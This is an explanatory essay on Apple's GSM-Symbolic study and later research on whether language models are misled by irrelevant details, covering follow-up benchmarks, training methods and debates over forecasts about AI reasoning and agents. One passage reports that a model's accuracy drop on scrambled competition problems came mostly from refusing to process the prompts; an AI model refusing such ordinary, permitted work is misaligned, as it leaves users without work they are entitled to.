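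A warning in the prompt would be a simple way to separate the two explanations. Ivanova and colleagues proposed telling models that "not all information might be relevant". With that warning, a model misled only by the conventions of school maths should recover most of the lost points, while one that cannot tell which facts matter should gain little. Apple's standard prompt gave no such warning. Shi's team found that a similar instruction helped, which gives some support to the first explanation, although they tested older models on different problems.

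### Filtering out the ambiguous clauses

In March 2026, a group of outside researchers tested the objection by classifying irrelevant clauses. Apple's clauses were not available, so the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write one for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, using the three published GSM-NoOp examples as a guide. This produced 945 usable problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and labelled only 117 (12%) as truly irrelevant.

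GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered the problems. On the full set, accuracy fell by almost as much as in Apple's study. On the 117 filtered problems, it fell by zero to two points, and none of these drops was statistically significant.

GPT-4o's result is the most informative, because Apple had tested the same model. The researchers used the version that was current when the GSM-Symbolic paper appeared, so progress since 2024 cannot explain why it did better. A fall of a few points could easily go unnoticed in such a small sample. But if GPT-4o had lost 32 points, as it did on Apple's problems, it would have made about 37 extra mistakes on the 117 questions. The result suggests that GPT-4o could ignore at least some kinds of irrelevant clause.

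One clause that the filter removed said that three of a basketball player's shots were actually worth two points each instead of three. That plausibly changes the player's total, so a model that used the clause may have been right and the answer key wrong. Faulty questions like this must account for some of the fall in accuracy on the full set. The researchers argue that Apple's clauses were probably similar, since they produced a similar fall. This is weak evidence, because two tests can be equally hard for different reasons, and none of Apple's three published clauses changes the answer as plainly as the basketball clause does.

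Another rejected clause was that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before. This is much like Liam's problem, in which an old price doesn't affect what he pays now, but GPT-5.5 did not classify the clause as truly irrelevant. The clauses that passed included a remark that four boys were siblings of some of the girls, which hardly anyone would try to use in a calculation. The filter may therefore have removed many of the clauses that lead models to make real mistakes, along with the unfair ones.

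Claude Opus 4.6 also labelled the clauses and accepted 36% of them. The two models' labels agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The falls in accuracy were indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection. This eases the worry about sample size, since the looser selection contains roughly 340 problems, but the design is still partly circular. If language models in general tend to mistake a certain kind of clause for a relevant one, a language model will probably label that clause ambiguous and remove it from the test. Human judges, or human scores on the same problems, would avoid this.

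Długosz and colleagues, who reran the tests with changed names and numbers, did not test irrelevant clauses. The rerun with filtered clauses is therefore the closest to a replication of GSM-NoOp, but it used different clauses and mostly different models.

### Text that could not matter

Yang and colleagues avoided the ambiguity with GSM-DC, a benchmark in which the added text is irrelevant by construction. Each problem starts as a network of quantities. A program picks out the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, then adds others that play no part in it. In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of Meat Markets. The problem also gives the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, which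 cannot affect the answer.

The team tested six models on problems of two to five steps with between one and fifteen irrelevant statements, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, xAI's Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one irrelevant statement and 19% of the time with fifteen. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Extra statements also did more harm on longer problems, lowering Grok-3-Beta's score much more at five steps than at two.

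Ambiguity cannot explain these falls, but strict marking may explain part of them. A solution failed if a single equation was wrong or used a quantity the model had not yet defined. Both models failed most of the five-step problems even with only one irrelevant statement, and final answers held up better than the written steps. But final answers are a lenient measure here, because GSM-DC keeps the numbers small by replacing each result with its remainder after division by five, so a pure guess is right about one time in five.

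GSM-DC also bears on Apple's doubt about further training, because training taught a small model to ignore irrelevant statements, though not to handle much longer problems. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, each on 30,000 problems. The version whose training problems contained irrelevant statements got every step right in 73.2% of test problems with such statements, compared with 35.9% for the version trained without them. These test problems had up to 15 steps, the longest in the training set. At 22 steps, both versions solved about 6%.

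Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, went further and added sentences that had nothing to do with the problem. They used an automated search to find sentences that misled a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, then tried them on reasoning models such as o1. According to heise online's *Cats irritate reasoning models*, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives doubled the chance of a wrong answer on simple maths problems. With three such additions, the error rate was more than 300% higher than usual. One of the three asked whether the answer could be a particular wrong number, which is closer to a misleading hint than to irrelevant text.

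A cat's sleeping habits obviously don't affect a sum, so these mistakes are a real weakness. But we can't infer much from them about how often ordinary irrelevant text does harm, because the sentences were selected for causing mistakes. A doubled error rate also means little without the starting rate, since a model that goes from 2% wrong to 4% is still right nearly all the time.

How closely irrelevant text resembles the question seems to matter more than whether it is present. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models became less accurate, and wrote longer chains of reasoning, as the irrelevant text grew more similar to the question. Making the irrelevant text longer did not lengthen the reasoning in the same way. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used maths problems in Bengali, the most harmful additions were quantities belonging to another person or thing in the story. One small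 model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Reasoning models did better but still lost 14 to 20 points, and they wrote about five times as much text per problem. Their loss is close to the 15 points o1-preview lost on GSM-NoOp. By contrast, in an experiment reported by The Decoder, other kinds of irrelevant material hardly affected o1-preview.

Logic puzzles don't rely on the conventions of school maths, because a rule either helps to prove the conclusion or it doesn't. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the openly available models stayed accurate on four-step deductions with 32 irrelevant rules added. Two fairly small models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9b, made no mistakes with 128 irrelevant rules, but DeepSeek-R1-14b, also a reasoning model, dropped to 65% accuracy with 64. *QMFOL* (2026) used logic problems of varying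 complexity and found that adding 20 irrelevant rules lowered accuracy, though by less for Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 than for most other models. With the extra rules, some answers changed from wrong to right.

The models in these later tests had more trouble with irrelevant details that looked as if they belonged in the calculation, and how much trouble depended on the model. A general inability to ignore irrelevant information would not produce such uneven results. They show a failure to judge relevance, which is part of understanding a problem, but the severity of that failure varies. Even Phi-3-mini solved 18% of the GSM-NoOp problems, and o1-preview solved more than three-quarters of them, although it wrongly took 10% off Liam's bill.

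## What has the paper been used to argue about the future of AI?

### From hypothesis to headline

In the abstract, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that scores fall because current language models cannot reason logically. Farajtabar, the senior author, was firmer on the social network X: "we found no evidence of formal reasoning in language models". Few readers took this literally, as a report only that the researchers had looked for such evidence and not found it.

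AppleInsider covered the paper under the headline *Apple's study proves that LLM-based AI models are flawed because they cannot reason*. On 13 October 2024 the technology forum Slashdot shared the article under a stronger headline, *Study Done By Apple AI Scientists Proves LLMs Have No Ability to Reason*.

Both pages also credited the study with a conclusion it does not contain: "There is just no way you can build reliable agents on this foundation". Marcus wrote that sentence in his own post about the paper. Apple's researchers did not test any agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

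One Slashdot commenter complained that the study had no human comparison group. An AppleInsider commenter countered that GPT-4o had solved the kiwi problem, although the commenter had split the key sentence in two and removed the word "but".

Within weeks, a newspaper column extended the claim to the future of AI. The Star ran *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can’t think*, by Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times, under a headline ending "and possibly never will". Hiltzik wrote that more than 20 models consistently got the kiwi problem wrong, but the paper prints wrong answers to it from two models, and o1-preview solved over three-quarters of the GSM-NoOp problems. The column also quotes Farajtabar's milder remark that pattern matching is "still a [weak] type of reasoning", though not genuine reasoning by other definitions.

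### Why more scale might not help

Put together from Marcus's post and Farajtabar's remarks, the forecasting argument runs roughly like this:

1. Irrelevant changes to a problem alter language models' answers, so the models do not reason.
2. The fault lies in the design of the models, not in their size or training.
3. More data and computing power will therefore not remove it.
4. Systems with this fault will not become reliable agents or reach general intelligence.

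According to The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*, Farajtabar argued mainly that more data, parameters and computing power would produce better pattern matchers but "not necessarily better reasoners". He thought coping with harder variations would probably take "exponentially more data". OpenAI took the opposite view, regarding o1 as the first true reasoning model and the basis for agents.

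Marcus made the claim about design. He had argued since 1998 that standard neural networks do not reliably extrapolate beyond the examples they learn from. He proposes symbol manipulation, in which a system applies explicit rules to variables. For example, a line of code that doubles x works for any number, including numbers its programmer never tried. Marcus wanted to combine symbol manipulation with neural networks, which is known as neurosymbolic AI, and called this "likely a necessary condition for going forward".

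Besides Apple's results, Marcus cited o1's falling scores on larger planning and multiplication problems, and language models' illegal moves in chess. He argued that these failures were too systematic to write off one by one. That is a fair reason to expect more failures of the same kind, but it doesn't show how common they will be in later models, which we would need to know to forecast their reliability.

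GSM-Symbolic cannot show that the design of language models causes the failures it reports. Even if every drop in scores was real and every irrelevant clause was fair, the experiments compared finished models that differed in size, data and training. To blame the design, researchers would have to vary it while holding the rest fixed. And o1-preview had already handled the added clauses that led smaller models to wrong answers. Its mistake on the problem about Liam's bill shows that a better model still had the weakness, but not that every later model must have it.

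Mirzadeh and colleagues are more cautious about what the models' design rules out than many who cite them. In their review of earlier theory, they write that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have limits that extra memory can ease. Space to write out intermediate steps can serve as this memory, but each problem then requires a great deal of text. They say it "remains unclear" whether models reason formally in practice.

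Others make a more modest argument, using the paper only as a warning about benchmarks. Contamination or practice on one kind of test can raise a model's score without making it better at real work. GSM-Symbolic supports this warning better than it supports the forecast, but the warning applies to falling scores too. Neither a score of 95% on school problems nor a drop to 80% on altered versions shows whether a model can do a job.

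### Two Apple papers from June 2025

Mirzadeh and colleagues doubted that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, would easily fix the weaknesses exposed by GSM-NoOp. Eight months later, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), including Samy Bengio, who also co-wrote the Apple paper, reported in *AbstRaL* that training models to turn a problem into symbols before solving it did help.

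In one example, Li is 12 and Jung is two years older. A larger model first replaces the numbers with the labels in0 and in1. The model in training then breaks the problem into smaller questions and answers them in symbols, here out0 = in0 + in1. A script extracts the equations, and an equation solver puts the numbers back in and gets 14.

The training had two stages. The models first learned to imitate worked solutions that the team had converted into symbols from GSM8K's training problems. Then came reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives rewards for good attempts. One reward was for a correct final answer. The other depended on how closely the model's equations matched the reference:

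reward = maximum × (1 − d/L)

Here d is the number of symbols to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, and L is the length of the longer version. If the model wrote a minus sign instead of the plus in Jung's equation, one of the five symbols would be wrong, and the model would still receive 80% of this reward.

Gao and colleagues tested models of up to eight billion parameters on GSM-Symbolic and on GSM-Plus, another set of altered GSM8K problems. One part of GSM-Plus adds conditions that are on topic but useless, much as GSM-NoOp does. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the smallest and the strongest model:

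| Model and method | 100 original questions | GSM-Symbolic | Full GSM8K | GSM8K with useless conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, eight-shot prompt | 38.0 | 34.0 | 42.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, imitation only | 36.0 | 29.6 | 35.7 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, full AbstRaL | 44.0 | 44.6 | 46.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, eight-shot prompt | 95.0 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, imitation only | 82.0 | 78.5 | 82.3 | 74.5 |
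| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, full AbstRaL | 91.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 82.3 |

With the full method, changing names and numbers barely lowered scores. Irrelevant conditions still lowered them, but the larger model lost about 7 points instead of 15.5. Part of that improvement is an artefact, because training also lowered the model's score on the ordinary problems by 2.6 points.

The imitation results partly support the doubts about fine-tuning, since both models did worse on GSM-Symbolic after imitation than with a simple prompt. The gains came from reinforcement learning, and the larger model may not have needed the symbols to achieve them. When the team applied reinforcement learning to ordinary worked solutions, that model reached 81.5% on the problems with useless conditions, almost as high as with AbstRaL. The same treatment lowered the small model's score to 15.2%, so the abstraction seems to have mattered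 a good deal for that model.

Marcus could fairly cite AbstRaL as support, because it uses variables and an equation solver. But when the team had each model do every step itself, without outside tools, scores hardly changed, and the larger model still got 90.0% on GSM-Symbolic. An ordinary network had learned to handle the variables, at least for school arithmetic, which is evidence against a fault that training cannot fix.

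The other June paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), restarted the argument by reporting that reasoning models solved small puzzles but almost no large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, where moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, the models began to fail at about eight disks, even with the solution method in the prompt. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, concluded that the chances of such models reaching artificial general intelligence "seem truly remote", but conceded that many people also fail with eight disks. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some of the paper's River Crossing puzzles had no solution and that models could write a short program to solve Hanoi with 15 disks. Apple's team dropped the disputed puzzles but replied that models also failed a River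 Crossing puzzle of only 11 moves, and that their first error in eight-disk Hanoi came around move 40 of 255, too early for output limits to be the cause. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found support for both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had trouble at about eight disks when asked for a few moves at a time, but it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs of travellers and a boat for four. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, set the question aside because he cared whether models were useful, not whether they led to general intelligence.

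### Harder mathematics

By late 2026 AI had gone far beyond school arithmetic. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). The proof settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. Also in November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

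No model can copy the solution to an open problem from its training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues define reasoning as taking logical steps to a novel goal, and few goals are more novel than proving a new theorem. If such a proof still counts as pattern matching at a very abstract level, it is hard to say what pattern matching is supposed to stop a model from doing.

These results don't show how reliably a model can solve altered versions of problems it already solves. To test this, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, altered 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems, in two ways. The original method of solution still worked for one version of each problem, but a change of only a few words made it fail for the other.

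| Model | Original | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2 | 28.7 | 14.3 |

Simple alterations hardly changed the two o1 models' scores. The large falls in the last column are harder to interpret, because the annotators deliberately made those problems more difficult, and a perfect reasoner with limited skill would lose points there too.

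The mistakes are more informative. In one original problem, the task is to find the chance that three people picked at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the second person picked must sit next to both the first and the third. Only a third of the orders in which three neighbors can be picked meet that condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes solved the original problem instead and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues judged that about 40% of o1-mini's errors, in a sample of 20, came from reusing a remembered method or assumption where it no longer applied. This is close to what Apple's researchers had described, although o1-mini still solved most of the altered problems.

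Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, and told the models how to unscramble it. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, mostly because the model refused to process the scrambled prompts, so that drop is little evidence about its mathematical ability.

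Even the strong results varied with the layout of the text. Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. A person unscrambling the text with a pencil would find both layouts about equally tedious. However, the test counted any response that reached a length limit as wrong, so some models may have hit the limit before they finished unscrambling.

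School math problems have become a weak test of the leading models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the 2026 rerun with filtered clauses, describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning scores are too near the top to separate good models from better ones. Models still show other weaknesses on the same problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) alters Apple's 100 original questions in seven ways at increasing strength. The stronger models largely coped with new wording and formats but did badly when a question had an impossible premise and the right response was not to answer.

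*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) presents cases in which leading models also still lost accuracy on altered versions of Olympiad-style problems. These are examples where the alterations succeeded in disrupting the models, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

### Solving hard problems and being reliable

A system can prove famous theorems and still be a poor agent. Suppose it has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and a program checks every attempt. Over 500 independent attempts, its chance of finding a valid proof is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. But if an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and nothing catches its errors, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>).

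Marcus's sentence about agents was a forecast about reliability, so the proofs of 2026 do not refute it. The tests on altered problems are more relevant, and they show that the best models have become much more consistent, though not perfectly so. That record does not support a claim as strong as "no way." Marcus was also talking about reliability when he told Hiltzik that a calculator right 85% of the time is "garbage," and his point still holds for any task where nobody checks the answer.

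Other forecasts concerned how capable the models could become. The preprint's forecast that the weaknesses would be more pronounced on harder mathematics has proved a poor guide to which problems AI can solve, but a better one to how its answers change when a problem is altered. Hiltzik's headline cannot be judged right or wrong without a definition of thinking. Farajtabar's prediction about scale is nearly as hard to judge, because any success can be attributed to better pattern matching.

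Marcus's case for neurosymbolic AI has held up better than his remarks about general intelligence. A proof checker applies fixed rules to symbols, so a computer-checked AI proof combines neural networks with symbolic tools, as he wanted. But the checker can only accept or reject a proof. The AI still had to find one, which Marcus doubted neural networks could do without help.
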